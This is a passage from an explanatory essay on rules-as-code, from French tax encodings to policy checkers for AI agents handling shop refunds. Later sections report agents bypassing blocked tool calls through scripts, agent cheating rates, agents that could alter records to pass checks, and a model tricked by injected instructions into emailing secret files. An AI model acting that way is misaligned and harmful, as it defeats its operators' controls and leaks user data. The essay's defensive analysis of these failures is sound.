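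Mlang modernised the compiler and left the tax rules in M. Merigoux and colleagues suggested that the authority should next design a successor language with better tools for translating tax law. Catala, which Merigoux developed with other colleagues, is an obvious candidate, since its users keep each article of law together with its code. But moving to Catala would be much more work than adopting Mlang, because somebody would have to find the article behind each rule and rewrite the rule. Catala is still under active development, and code.gouv.fr, a French government catalogue of software, recorded an update to its code on 27 March 2026. But its documentation describes a research project with an unstable compiler, which would be a considerable risk in a system that calculates a whole country's income tax.

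### Pilots without a yearly deadline

The French authority must maintain its code because it has to calculate the tax every year. Most rules-as-code pilots have had no such deadline. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Rules as Code (RaC)* (Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf, 2022) listed government projects or reports in New Zealand, New South Wales, Canada, France and Jersey. It described official involvement as still tentative, with few running applications for the public to see, and compared it with governments' hesitant start at publishing legislation online in the mid-1990s.

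For New Zealand, New South Wales and Canada, Mowbray and colleagues cite mainly a discovery report, a press release and a blog post, which projects typically produce early on. It is unclear who, if anyone, still maintains those encodings or the one from a pilot by GovCMS, the Australian government's shared website platform. Jersey's drafting office, by contrast, was still publishing material about its project in 2026. Readers should assume that an encoding without a named maintainer is out of date, since a single amendment is enough to make it wrong.

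Supporters of rules as code also disagree about who should maintain it. Mowbray and colleagues want an organisation's own legal and administrative staff to write and update the code with as little help from programmers as possible, so their DataLex system uses a language close to ordinary English. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko don't expect lawyers to write code. They think maintainable code takes engineering skill, and lawyers should watch and review. The French tax program gives some support to both views. It had come to depend on the few people who understood a private language, which is what Mowbray and colleagues want to avoid. But its worst part was the C code that staff had added because they lacked the expertise to extend that language.

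Mowbray and colleagues also propose keeping the encoded law separate from the code that delivers a service, which seems right whoever does the work. A programmer can then redesign a benefits website without changing the benefit rules, or amend the rules without searching through the website's code. The shop should likewise keep its refund rules separate from the software that sends messages and moves money.

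### What tests can catch

Mistakes in this kind of software can be expensive. *CUTECat* cites Phoenix, a Canadian government payroll system that was meant to save $70 million a year. It instead caused pay problems for more than half of the country's civil servants and $2.2 billion in unplanned spending.

The most direct check on an encoding is to have a lawyer and a programmer write it together. In French agencies, lawyers traditionally write a detailed specification in ordinary language instead, and programmers turn it into code, often without opening the statute. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko interviewed staff at one administration and found that the specification was often ambiguous or incomplete, so programmers spent hours on the phone to the lawyers. Lawyers also wrote the test cases, but tight budgets limited their number and quality.

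Working in pairs catches misunderstandings sooner, but it's slow. Four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered about 15% of section 121. The researchers also showed the code for part of that section to 15 French law students, who reacted fairly well to having the law and code together. Even after a question-and-answer session, the students gave mixed answers about whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required. The researchers attributed this to the students' unfamiliarity with American tax law. That is plausible, but a tax authority would need its lawyers to certify the code. A pair can also agree on a wrong reading. In the bankruptcy experiment by Escher and colleagues, most of the teams that included a law student still produced a faulty tool.

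Another check is to compare the program with an official calculator, as the Catala researchers did for French family benefits. The results matched, but the state's simulator didn't cover children in the custody of social services, so the researchers read its source code. They found that the code applied an income cap to single-child families in France's overseas territories, even though the law lifts the cap for them. The maintainers corrected the error. The comparison had missed it because none of the test cases involved such a family, and two people reading different parts of the statute could easily have missed it too.

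Software can generate far more test cases than people can write. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko began testing Mlang with 476 usable cases that the tax authority's lawyers had written. Random changes to these produced 1,267 more, but they were too similar to the originals to exercise much new code. The researchers then used a fuzzer, a program that keeps altering inputs and favours those that make the software behave in new ways. It produced about 30,000 valid test households, which they reduced to 275 that exercised the same code. These tested calculations that the lawyers' cases had missed and exposed a few bugs in Mlang.

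Mlang had an advantage in testing because the old system could supply the expected answers. Its results matched the old system's on all of the lawyers' tests and the randomly altered ones. This is good evidence that Mlang does what the old system did. But if the old system's programmers had misread an article in 1993, Mlang would reproduce their mistake.

A new encoding usually has no older system to copy, but a test generator can still find problems in it. *CUTECat* illustrates this with a made-up tax of 20%. Households that earn no more than $10,000 pay 10%, and those with three or more children pay 15%. The tool tries a household that earns $8,000 and has three children. Both exceptions apply, so the program stops with a conflict error. Someone then has to ask what the law intends for poor families with several children, and can do so before one of them files a return.

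But if the programmer had typed 12% instead of 10%, the program would still run without an error, so a lawyer has to compare the results with the law. For French housing benefits, the tool generated 186,390 tests in under seven hours of computing time. A lawyer who spent one minute on each would need more than 3,100 hours.

Someone therefore has to choose a manageable number of cases for people to judge. *Rules as Code - An Open approach* (2025), published on the EU's Interoperable Europe website, recommends that the owners of a policy set the basic requirements for testing and accept or reject the results, without having to write the tests themselves. For the shop, this could mean that the head of customer service spends an hour on thirty short cases.

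After each amendment, the programmer should rerun all the earlier cases as regression tests, which show whether an edit has changed an answer that should have stayed the same. These tests need upkeep too. Many of the French authority's handwritten tests dated from earlier editions of the tax code and described households that the current rules would reject. Regression tests can also preserve old mistakes, because a test whose expected answer was wrong from the start will fail when a programmer corrects the code.

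All these methods compare the code with something else people have produced, such as an older program, a calculator or a lawyer's answer to a case. The lawyer's answer is the best of these, but it covers only one case and depends on one person's reading of the law. More tests make errors less likely, but they can't prove that the code matches the law, because nobody has a complete list of correct answers to test against.

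### Sixty days from 1 March

Suppose the shop announces, "From 1 March 2027, the time limit in clause 1 is 60 days." A customer received a jacket on 10 February and asks for a refund on 20 March, 38 days later. The jacket is unused and has no defects. The old limit would rule out the refund and the new one would allow it.

The announcement doesn't specify which orders it covers. There are at least three reasonable readings:

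- **Delivery date.** The new limit covers goods delivered on or after 1 March.
- **Request date.** It covers every request made on or after 1 March.
- **Still open.** It covers new deliveries, and also earlier ones whose 30 days had not run out by 1 March.

| Delivered | Refund requested | Days | Delivery date | Request date | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | 5 March | 54 | Refuse | Refund | Refuse |
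| 10 February | 20 March | 38 | Refuse | Refund | Refund |
| 20 February | 10 March | 18 | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| 2 March | 20 April | 49 | Refund | Refund | Refund |

The delivery-date reading is the most predictable, because customers know their limit when the parcel arrives and it never changes. But it will annoy the customer with the jacket, who has read "60 days" on the website. The request-date reading is generous but revives expired claims. The January customer's claim expires on 9 February and becomes valid again on 1 March, so somebody the shop refused in late February could ask again a few days later and get the money. The third reading avoids this, but staff will find it harder to explain.

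In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha and colleagues propose checking each of an AI agent's acts against the law in force at the time of that act. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't settle whether the new text covers the jacket, which was delivered in February but would be refunded on 20 March, when the new text is in force. Legislative drafters handle this with a transitional provision, a clause that specifies which existing cases a change affects. The shop can do the same by adding one sentence: "This applies to orders delivered on or after that date."

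With that sentence, the rules become:

```
the time limit for order x is 30 days
  if x was delivered before 1 March 2027

the time limit for order x is 60 days
  if x was delivered on or after 1 March 2027

a request on order x is in time
  if it was made within the time limit for x
```

A hurried programmer would probably wait until 1 March and change 30 to 60. The new limit would then apply to every request the checker handles from that day, whatever the delivery date, although nobody chose that rule. This also differs slightly from the request-date reading. Suppose goods arrived on 25 January and the customer asked for a refund on 27 February, day 33, but the agent reaches the request on 2 March. The edited program would approve the refund, even though the old limit applied when the customer asked. The edit also removes the old limit from the running code, so if a customer complains in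 April about a refusal in January, staff who rerun the case will get the wrong answer.

The four rows of the table make good regression tests if each test includes its dates. The test "unused jacket, day 38, refuse" was clear enough when the shop wrote it, but without dates nobody can tell whether it should still pass in March. If the programmer writes the new tests before editing the code, the policy's owner will also have to choose a reading of the policy for the first two rows.

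The rules of thumb for clause 4 still mention day 30. Suppose a customer whose order arrived after the change is in hospital from day 29 to day 55 and asks for a refund on day 65. Under the old rule, the checker accepts her excuse automatically, because she was in hospital on day 30 and asked within 14 days of leaving. But under the new limit she had five days at home to ask. Her hospital stay may still be a reasonable excuse, and a supervisor should decide. If the rule refers to "the last day of the time limit" instead of day 30, it no longer applies to her, and the checker sends her request to a supervisor.

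## Applying these lessons to usage policies for AI agents

A shop that encodes its own refund policy can ask the policy's author what an unclear clause means and rewrite it immediately, which the Imperial team that encoded the Nationality Act couldn't do. But the shop also has problems that team didn't face. The check runs before the shop pays the refund, some of the facts come from a chat with the customer, and the agent may try another way to issue the refund if the checker blocks its first attempt. No court reviews whether the checker applies the policy correctly.

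### Traffic rules for automated vehicles

Road rules for automated vehicles are the nearest precedent, because a car, like an AI agent, has to apply encoded law while it acts. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) encodes some of the German rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. The rules need these operators because overtaking involves a sequence of events. Each encoded rule requires the car to behave in a certain way whenever a premise holds, and any exceptions are written into the premise.

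German law forbids drivers to speed up while another car is overtaking them. With □ for "always", the encoding is roughly:

$$\Box\,(\text{right} \land \text{near} \implies \lnot\,\text{accelerating})$$

In words, a car to the right of another car and near it must not accelerate. The researchers set "near" at 3 metres and counted anything above 0.5 m/s² as accelerating. The formula doesn't mention overtaking. The researchers reasoned that, since the law prohibits overtaking on the right, a nearby car on the left must be the one overtaking. But the law makes an exception for dense traffic, where the right-hand lane may move faster. A driver who lawfully speeds up past a slow queue on the left would therefore break the encoded rule.

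Several terms had no exact meaning to encode. The law allows a driver to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed. A court had set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and the researchers used it for cars because they had no other figure. The law also gives no figure for dense traffic, so they defined it as at least eight other vehicles within 20 metres. An overtaking driver must return to the right as soon as possible. The researchers relaxed this to a ban on returning before it is safe, so a car that never returns still complies.

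Two rules also contradicted each other. Traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let cars from that lane merge in turn. The law doesn't specify which rule prevails, and the researchers suggested clarifying this in a future amendment.

They then checked recordings of real traffic against the encoded rules. On the German road, drivers followed too closely about 8% of the time, and roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. The recordings also helped the researchers correct their definitions. They reasoned that a violation rate near 100% probably meant an error in the encoding.

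Recordings from China show that congestion can also cause a high violation rate. In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) checked vehicles on congested highways against rules with exact numbers, including a minimum speed of 100 km/h in the left of two lanes and a minimum gap of 50 metres. Of the vehicles, 95% broke the encoded speed rule and 84% broke the distance rule, mostly because of the congestion. The encoding followed the wording of the law, but that wording suits free-flowing traffic. A self-driving car that treated the speed rule as a hard constraint could not comply in the left lane of a traffic jam.

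Another article allows a lane change only if it does not "impede" other vehicles. Yu and colleagues counted a driver as impeded if they had to brake or swerve noticeably, and looked for a minimum gap that would separate harmless lane changes from harmful ones. Their best formula missed only eight harmful lane changes but flagged 160 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 24%. Someone can review false alarms in a report afterwards, but a constraint with the same error rate would have blocked those 160 harmless lane changes.

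*Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, by Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, keeps the vague terms as atoms. Queensland's rule 140 forbids overtaking unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. In defeasible deontic logic, the rule becomes a prohibition, a permission with two conditions, and a line that ranks the permission above the prohibition. The hard part is then deciding whether "can safely overtake" is true. For the overtaking rules, the team wrote 694 database queries that look up details such as speed and position in data from a driving simulator. The encoded rule doesn't show what "safely" means, so anyone who wants to know has to read the queries. A later article, *Traffic rules compliance checking of automated vehicle maneuvers* (2024), presents a framework for finding which rules and open-textured terms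 need further interpretation.

These three projects monitor driving without controlling it. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) proposes a system that informs the car of the rules for its situation but stays separate from the car's decision-making. A refund checker has more power than these systems because it can stop a refund.

### An author to ask, but no court

If a shop's rule gave a result as absurd as a 100 km/h minimum in a traffic jam, the shop could rewrite it that day. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) explains that the American absurdity doctrine lets a court disregard or modify a provision when applying it would give a result that no reasonable person could endorse. A checker can't set a rule aside or change it in this way, so the shop needs a named person who can override the checker.

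Translating a policy into formal rules involves much less guesswork when the policy's author is available. Palumbo and colleagues point out that when a translated rule fails validation, the error may be in the translation or in the policy itself. In a shop, the same manager can correct both, but that manager may also be responsible for the refund budget, which could influence the corrections.

He and colleagues observe that the methods companies use to train models on written principles have no counterpart to appellate review or to legislative history, the record of debates and reports that helps a court work out the purpose of an unclear provision. A refund checker has the same gaps. A customer can sue the shop over a kettle, but no outside body checks whether the code matches the policy. Robodebt showed how long an agency can keep applying a reading that favours it, even in a country with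 courts.

An agent's rules also come from several parties. The model's developer sets limits on its behaviour, the shop writes the refund policy, and the customer gives instructions within both. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for coding agents that ranks such layers. It enforces rules in the operating system's kernel, the core program through which other programs reach files and the network. The agent can add stricter rules for itself but can't remove or weaken those loaded before it starts.

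This protects well against an agent that an attacker has misled. But ActPlane gives higher authority to any rule loaded before the start, even if another AI agent wrote it. In a test on 361 personal-assistant tasks, agent-generated rules loaded this way prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour. The rules were useful, but their higher authority doesn't mean that anyone entitled to make policy had approved them.

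The ranking also leaves customers unprotected. If each layer can only add refusals, the shop is safe from its agent, but a junior manager can still add "no refunds on clearance items" to the code even though the published policy contains no such rule.

The law of agency covers a similar three-way relationship between a principal, an agent who acts for the principal, and outsiders who deal with the agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) uses that law as a list of harms to prevent and doesn't apply it directly to software. Part of the paper's solution is ordinary engineering. An agent reaches a payment system through a programming interface, which can refuse anything the agent has no authority to do. The paper also finds that computer science has no equivalent of a human agent's duty of loyalty, and argues that developers should train AI agents for loyalty.

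An interface gives the outsider less protection. Desai and Riedl mention that Air Canada was liable after its customer-service chatbot promised a price the airline didn't want to offer. If the shop's agent promises a customer a refund and the checker then blocks it, the shop may still owe her the money, but a checker on the refund tool has no record of the promise. The policies that Mondl and colleagues generated have the same limit, since they can deny a tool call but can't control what the agent writes to a user.

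### Why code that compiles can still be wrong

Palumbo and colleagues say that when a language model translates a written policy into code, the translation carries no formal guarantee. The model may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or misstate a condition.

Their system also shows how easily valid code can be wrong. It blocks an action if any rule denies it, whatever the other rules allow. Suppose the shop's programmer writes clause 2 in the system's language, Datalog, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

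```
Deny(a)  :- Refund(a), Personalised(a).
Allow(a) :- Refund(a), SellerError(a).
```

This follows the order of the sentence and compiles, but the exception never takes effect. The first rule blocks the refund on a mug with a misspelt name, and no permission can undo that. The exception has to go inside the prohibition:

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), Personalised(a), not SellerError(a).
```

A compiler accepts both versions because it checks whether code follows the rules of the programming language, not whether it matches the meaning of clause 2.

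In the ActPlane study, Zheng and colleagues extracted 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and classed 607 as enforceable by watching commands, files and network connections. A coding agent running GPT-5.5 turned all 607 into rules that compiled, at about three cents each, and only two needed a second attempt.

Two AI agents cross-checked all 607 rules for correctness, and people reviewed a random 100. Zheng and colleagues give no error rate for this check. Even if the reviewers had found no mistakes, an error rate of up to about 3%, or some 18 of the 607 rules, would still be plausible.

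One of their example rules shows what a translation can leave out. It requires a coding agent to run the tests before it commits a change (records it in the project's history). The lines starting with # are added explanations.

```
# Stop the agent from committing a change
kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
  # unless the tests have run and passed
  unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0
  # since the last edit to a Go source file
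  since write "**/*.go"
```

As written, the rule appears to accept a run of just one of the project's tests. It also doesn't require a new run after an edit to a data file that the tests use. The project's owner might be happy with both, but should know about them.

In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues sampled 38 of the 607 policies, had Claude Opus 4.6 translate them into rules, and tested the rules on 190 sessions of simulated coding work. The agent broke a policy in 114 sessions and complied in the other 76. The rules detected 77% of the violations. They also caused wrong interventions in 18 of the compliant sessions, in 17 of them because a rule was too broad. The researchers had designed the compliant sessions to resemble violations, so the rate of wrong interventions is probably lower in ordinary work.

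The translating model then received evidence about the 28 violations the system had failed to handle, and revised its rules once. The new rules handled 26 of them correctly. So the errors were easy to fix once found, although a rerun on the same sessions can't show how well the revised rules would work on new ones.

The tool in *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) generates both access policies and tests for them. It accepted 389 of 485 access rules written in ordinary English as clear enough to translate, and produced 371 policies that compiled. Of these, 99% passed a test in which the policy should refuse access, and 82% passed one in which it should grant access. The 99% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the policies refuse access by default and one that refused everybody would pass that test.

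Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy blame most of the failures in the second group on badly generated tests. They may be right, but one pipeline writes both the policy and its tests, so the same misreading of a sentence can end up in both. They plan to separate policy generation from test generation.

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) compared model-written rules with rules that people had written from the same documents. With an added checking and repair step, GPT-5-mini scored 0.98 out of 1 at finding the passages that contained a rule. For the conditions under which each rule applies, its similarity to the human version was only 0.43. Another model estimated that similarity, so a low score doesn't always mean a wrong rule. Still, the result suggests that reviewers should check the conditions first.

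Datla and colleagues also used a model to classify whether each rule could have a clear pass-or-fail test. It classified 86% of the rules from HIPAA as testable, but only a third of those from the EU's AI Act. A company that wants to turn its ethical principles into constraints should expect a share closer to a third.

Wrong code can also look convincing. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026), GPT-4 translated four legal statements, and three of the results ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong norm. Two of them imposed a duty on the wrong people, and one of those had the correct expectation in its comments. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes. But a manager who can't read code will tend to read the comments, so the shop should show decided cases to the manager instead.

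### When a mistake takes effect at once

A checker's mistake takes effect before anyone can appeal. Wrong payments and wrong refusals need different remedies, because the shop may never recover money it has paid out, while a customer who is wrongly refused has to notice the mistake and complain.

Mondl and colleagues measured how much of a written policy their generated rules covered, but not whether agents could still do their jobs under those rules. They tested the rules on recorded sessions of medical-records agents. One set of sessions came from ordinary tasks, which the agents had done under another team's hand-written guardrails. In that set, the generated rules blocked 85 of the 86 sessions in which an agent tried to change a record.

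The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. Both sound reasonable for a hospital. But the sessions were recordings, so the agents could not respond to a refusal. A live agent might have asked for confirmation and continued, or it might have got stuck.

Live tests are more encouraging. Palumbo and colleagues tested three models on simulated airline and retail customer service. When their checker blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could try again. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. The benchmark requires agents to follow the company's policy, so preventing a forbidden booking can improve the score.

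Explaining violations to agents seems to matter a great deal. In the ActPlane experiment, when the system detected a violation and explained it, agents then complied in 98% of cases, compared with 31% after a bare refusal.

Supervisor approval, as in clause 3, also worked well. Palumbo and colleagues tested a drug-safety system whose agents needed approval before they queried a US government database. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without enforcement and none with it, and they still reached the right answer in every trial. The encoding made each approval valid for a single agent session. The shop also has to decide what an approval covers, because clause 3 doesn't specify whether a supervisor approves one payment or everything on an order.

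Protecting agents against hostile text reduced their usefulness much more. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether instructions hidden in documents and messages can hijack an agent, Palumbo and colleagues' policy cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. But the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%, and to 33.2% under a stricter policy that blocked important actions once the agent had read any untrusted text. These agents used GPT-4o, an old model, and newer models may recover better from a refusal.

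A shop would soon switch off a checker that blocked a fifth of its valid refunds. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to disable protections that get in the way. Holding doubtful refunds for staff to review avoids both blocking valid refunds and approving invalid ones, as long as staff can keep up.

### Who supplies the facts

Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee depends on every relevant action passing through the checker and on the checker receiving accurate facts. Most of the legal projects could rely on an official to verify the facts, for example by asking for a birth certificate. A checker on an agent gets its facts from the conversation and from tool calls, which the agent writes.

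In the airline test, one rule blocks a booking with luggage unless the customer has asked for bags, which the software has to infer from the conversation. Suppose a customer writes, "I'll have my skis with me." If the software doesn't recognise this as a request, it records nothing. Datalog treats a missing fact as false, so the checker blocks the booking. The Imperial team had the same problem with negation as failure, though the cause there was a missing record rather than a misunderstood sentence.

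The refund tool would have a worse problem if the checker accepted the agent's own entries as proof. By entering "defective" in a call's reason field, the agent would in effect decide the case itself. The programmer should take each fact from a source that the agent can't edit, such as the courier for the delivery date, the supervisors' log for the approval, and the warehouse for the inspection result.

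Some facts exist only in free text, and the shop could ask a second language model to judge them. Palumbo and colleagues allow a policy to call such a model, as an explicit design choice. But results from Zheng and colleagues suggest caution. In their comparison, a filter that used a language model to decide whether to allow each tool call led to a correct outcome in 48% of sessions, against 76% for ActPlane.

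The filter's results also depended more on the model in use than ActPlane's did. Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different model and measured agreement between the two runs on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ActPlane scored 0.85 and the filter 0.59. If a shop relied on such a filter, a software update that changed the model could also change how its refund policy was applied.

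A model that reads a customer's email also reads any instructions the customer has put in it. In another of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, had instructions not to leak secrets. But after reading a document that claimed a compliance audit required the secret files, the model emailed them to the attacker in all five trials.

The shop can reduce the risk by asking the model a narrow question, such as whether the customer *says* the kettle is broken. Whether the kettle *is* broken is a separate atom, and an email can't prove it. The shop can also limit what the model's answer can trigger, so that the model can refer a refund to a person for approval but can't release it.

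### Agents that find another way

Taxpayers also look for gaps in rules, but an agent can try a dozen ways around a rule in a minute. It can do so without hostile intent, because an agent trained to complete tasks may try something else when a call fails.

In some sessions of the ActPlane experiment, the agent broke a rule indirectly, either by writing the forbidden step into a script and running it, or by running a harmless-looking file that contained the step. Filters that examined only tool calls caught almost none of the second kind, because the call only showed an ordinary-looking file being run. ActPlane caught many of them because it monitors what programs do to files and the network. It also has gaps. For example, a rule that matches the `git` command doesn't match a different program that does the same job.

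Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's "Frontier Hazard Tracker" (December 2026) tested agents in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates don't carry over directly to a refund desk, where an agent may have more or less reason to cheat. But at even the lowest of these rates, a shop with 50,000 requests a year would have about 400 cases of cheating.

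The shop's agent may have other tools that give customers something of value, such as store credit, discount codes and replacement goods. If clause 3 covers only the refund tool, the agent can issue $300 in store credit without asking anyone. The programmer can prevent this by limiting the total value the agent can give a customer on one order, whichever tools it uses. This limit also applies when the agent splits a refund into two. But it goes beyond the words of clause 3, so the policy's owner has to approve it.

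Explaining why an action was blocked can help an agent follow a rule or get around it. An agent that sees "Blocked: no defect on record" might ask the customer for a photograph, but a less scrupulous agent would learn which record to change. The message does little harm if the agent can't edit that record. The shop can also pass an order to a person after the second refusal, so that the agent doesn't keep trying variations.

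### Changes to tools and models

Unlike an encoded statute, a constraint on an agent can easily go out of date even if neither its source text nor how people interpret it changes.

Changes to an agent's tools can stop a rule from working as intended. Mondl and colleagues generate a description of the permitted data from the tools' definitions, and check every rule against it when the policy loads. If somebody renames a field, the check fails at once, whereas an unchecked rule might silently stop matching anything. But the check can't detect a change of meaning. Suppose refunds above $200 need a supervisor's approval, and the refund tool's amount field switches from dollars to cents. The field still contains a number, so the rule passes the check, but every refund above $2 now needs approval. The opposite switch is more expensive, because if the limit was written as 20,000 cents and the tool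 starts sending dollars, the agent can refund up to $20,000 without approval.

Rules also depend on details that the policy never mentions. Zheng and colleagues found that 74% of the policies that software could check relied on something outside their own text, such as which command runs a project's tests. If the project adopts a new test command, someone has to edit the rule even though the policy's text hasn't changed.

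The same rules can also affect models differently. When Palumbo and colleagues switched on enforcement in the airline test, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. The shop should therefore rerun its test cases after any change to the policy, the tools or the model. For a new model, it should also let the agent attempt some refunds that the policy forbids, because a fixed list of tool calls can't show what a different agent will try.

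### Relying on judgement instead

The shop could also write fewer rules and trust the agent's judgement more. Developers already train models on principles that call for judgement. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, as He and colleagues describe it, a model drafts an answer, a copy of the model criticises the draft against a written principle, and the first model revises it. One principle is to favour whatever "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to say.

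Judgement suits an open term like the one in clause 4, but it leaves no fixed reading for anyone to inspect. In an experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift and was told to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. When the model learned of a lockdown against a deadly virus, it locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe. Later, under the same law, it let them out on the grounds that keeping them there now risked more harm than good.

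He et al. tried two remedies borrowed from legal practice. The first is to rewrite an ambiguous rule until interpreters disagree less about whether a response complies with it. The second is to specify which method of interpretation to use, much as canons of construction guide a judge. On 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations, both remedies significantly improved agreement across a panel of interpreters.

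Agreement among interpreters helps customers, whose treatment would otherwise depend on luck. But interpreters can agree on a wrong reading, as several of the bankruptcy teams did.

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) likewise suggest that methods of legal interpretation could guide AI systems in cases the rules don't settle. They treat compliance with law as a minimum standard that other safety methods have to build on.

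A shop can use both approaches. Code should enforce the $200 limit, because no argument from a customer or an agent should change it. Within that limit, the agent can use judgement about whether to ask for a photograph or how to summarise a customer's excuse for the supervisor. The shop could also let the agent accept late requests for cheap goods, since a wrong refund on a $15 T-shirt costs less than a supervisor's time.

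### Which lessons carry over

Most of the legal projects' methods still work for the shop, but several need an extra step, and two of their working assumptions fail.

| Lesson or assumption from encoded law | Transfers? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sort single conditions, not whole clauses | Fully | A usage policy also mixes dates, opinions and discretion in one sentence |
| Check how the language ranks rules and exceptions | Fully | An exception can compile and never take effect |
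| Give missing facts their own outcome | Fully | The checker acts at once, so a wrong guess costs more |
| Compare independent encodings | Partly | A second encoding is cheap, but models can share a misreading |
| Name an owner and record each reading | Partly | The owner can answer the same day but has a stake in the answer |
| Leave open terms to a person | Partly | A busy agent can raise more questions than staff can answer carefully |
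| Match the code to the layout of the text | Partly | The code also depends on tools and records that the text doesn't mention |
| Rerun old cases after an amendment | Partly | A new tool or model calls for a rerun too, with attempts to get round the rules |
| Accept the facts as entered | Not | The agent or the customer may have written them |
| Let appeals correct the code | Not | The checker has already acted, and no outside body reviews its code |
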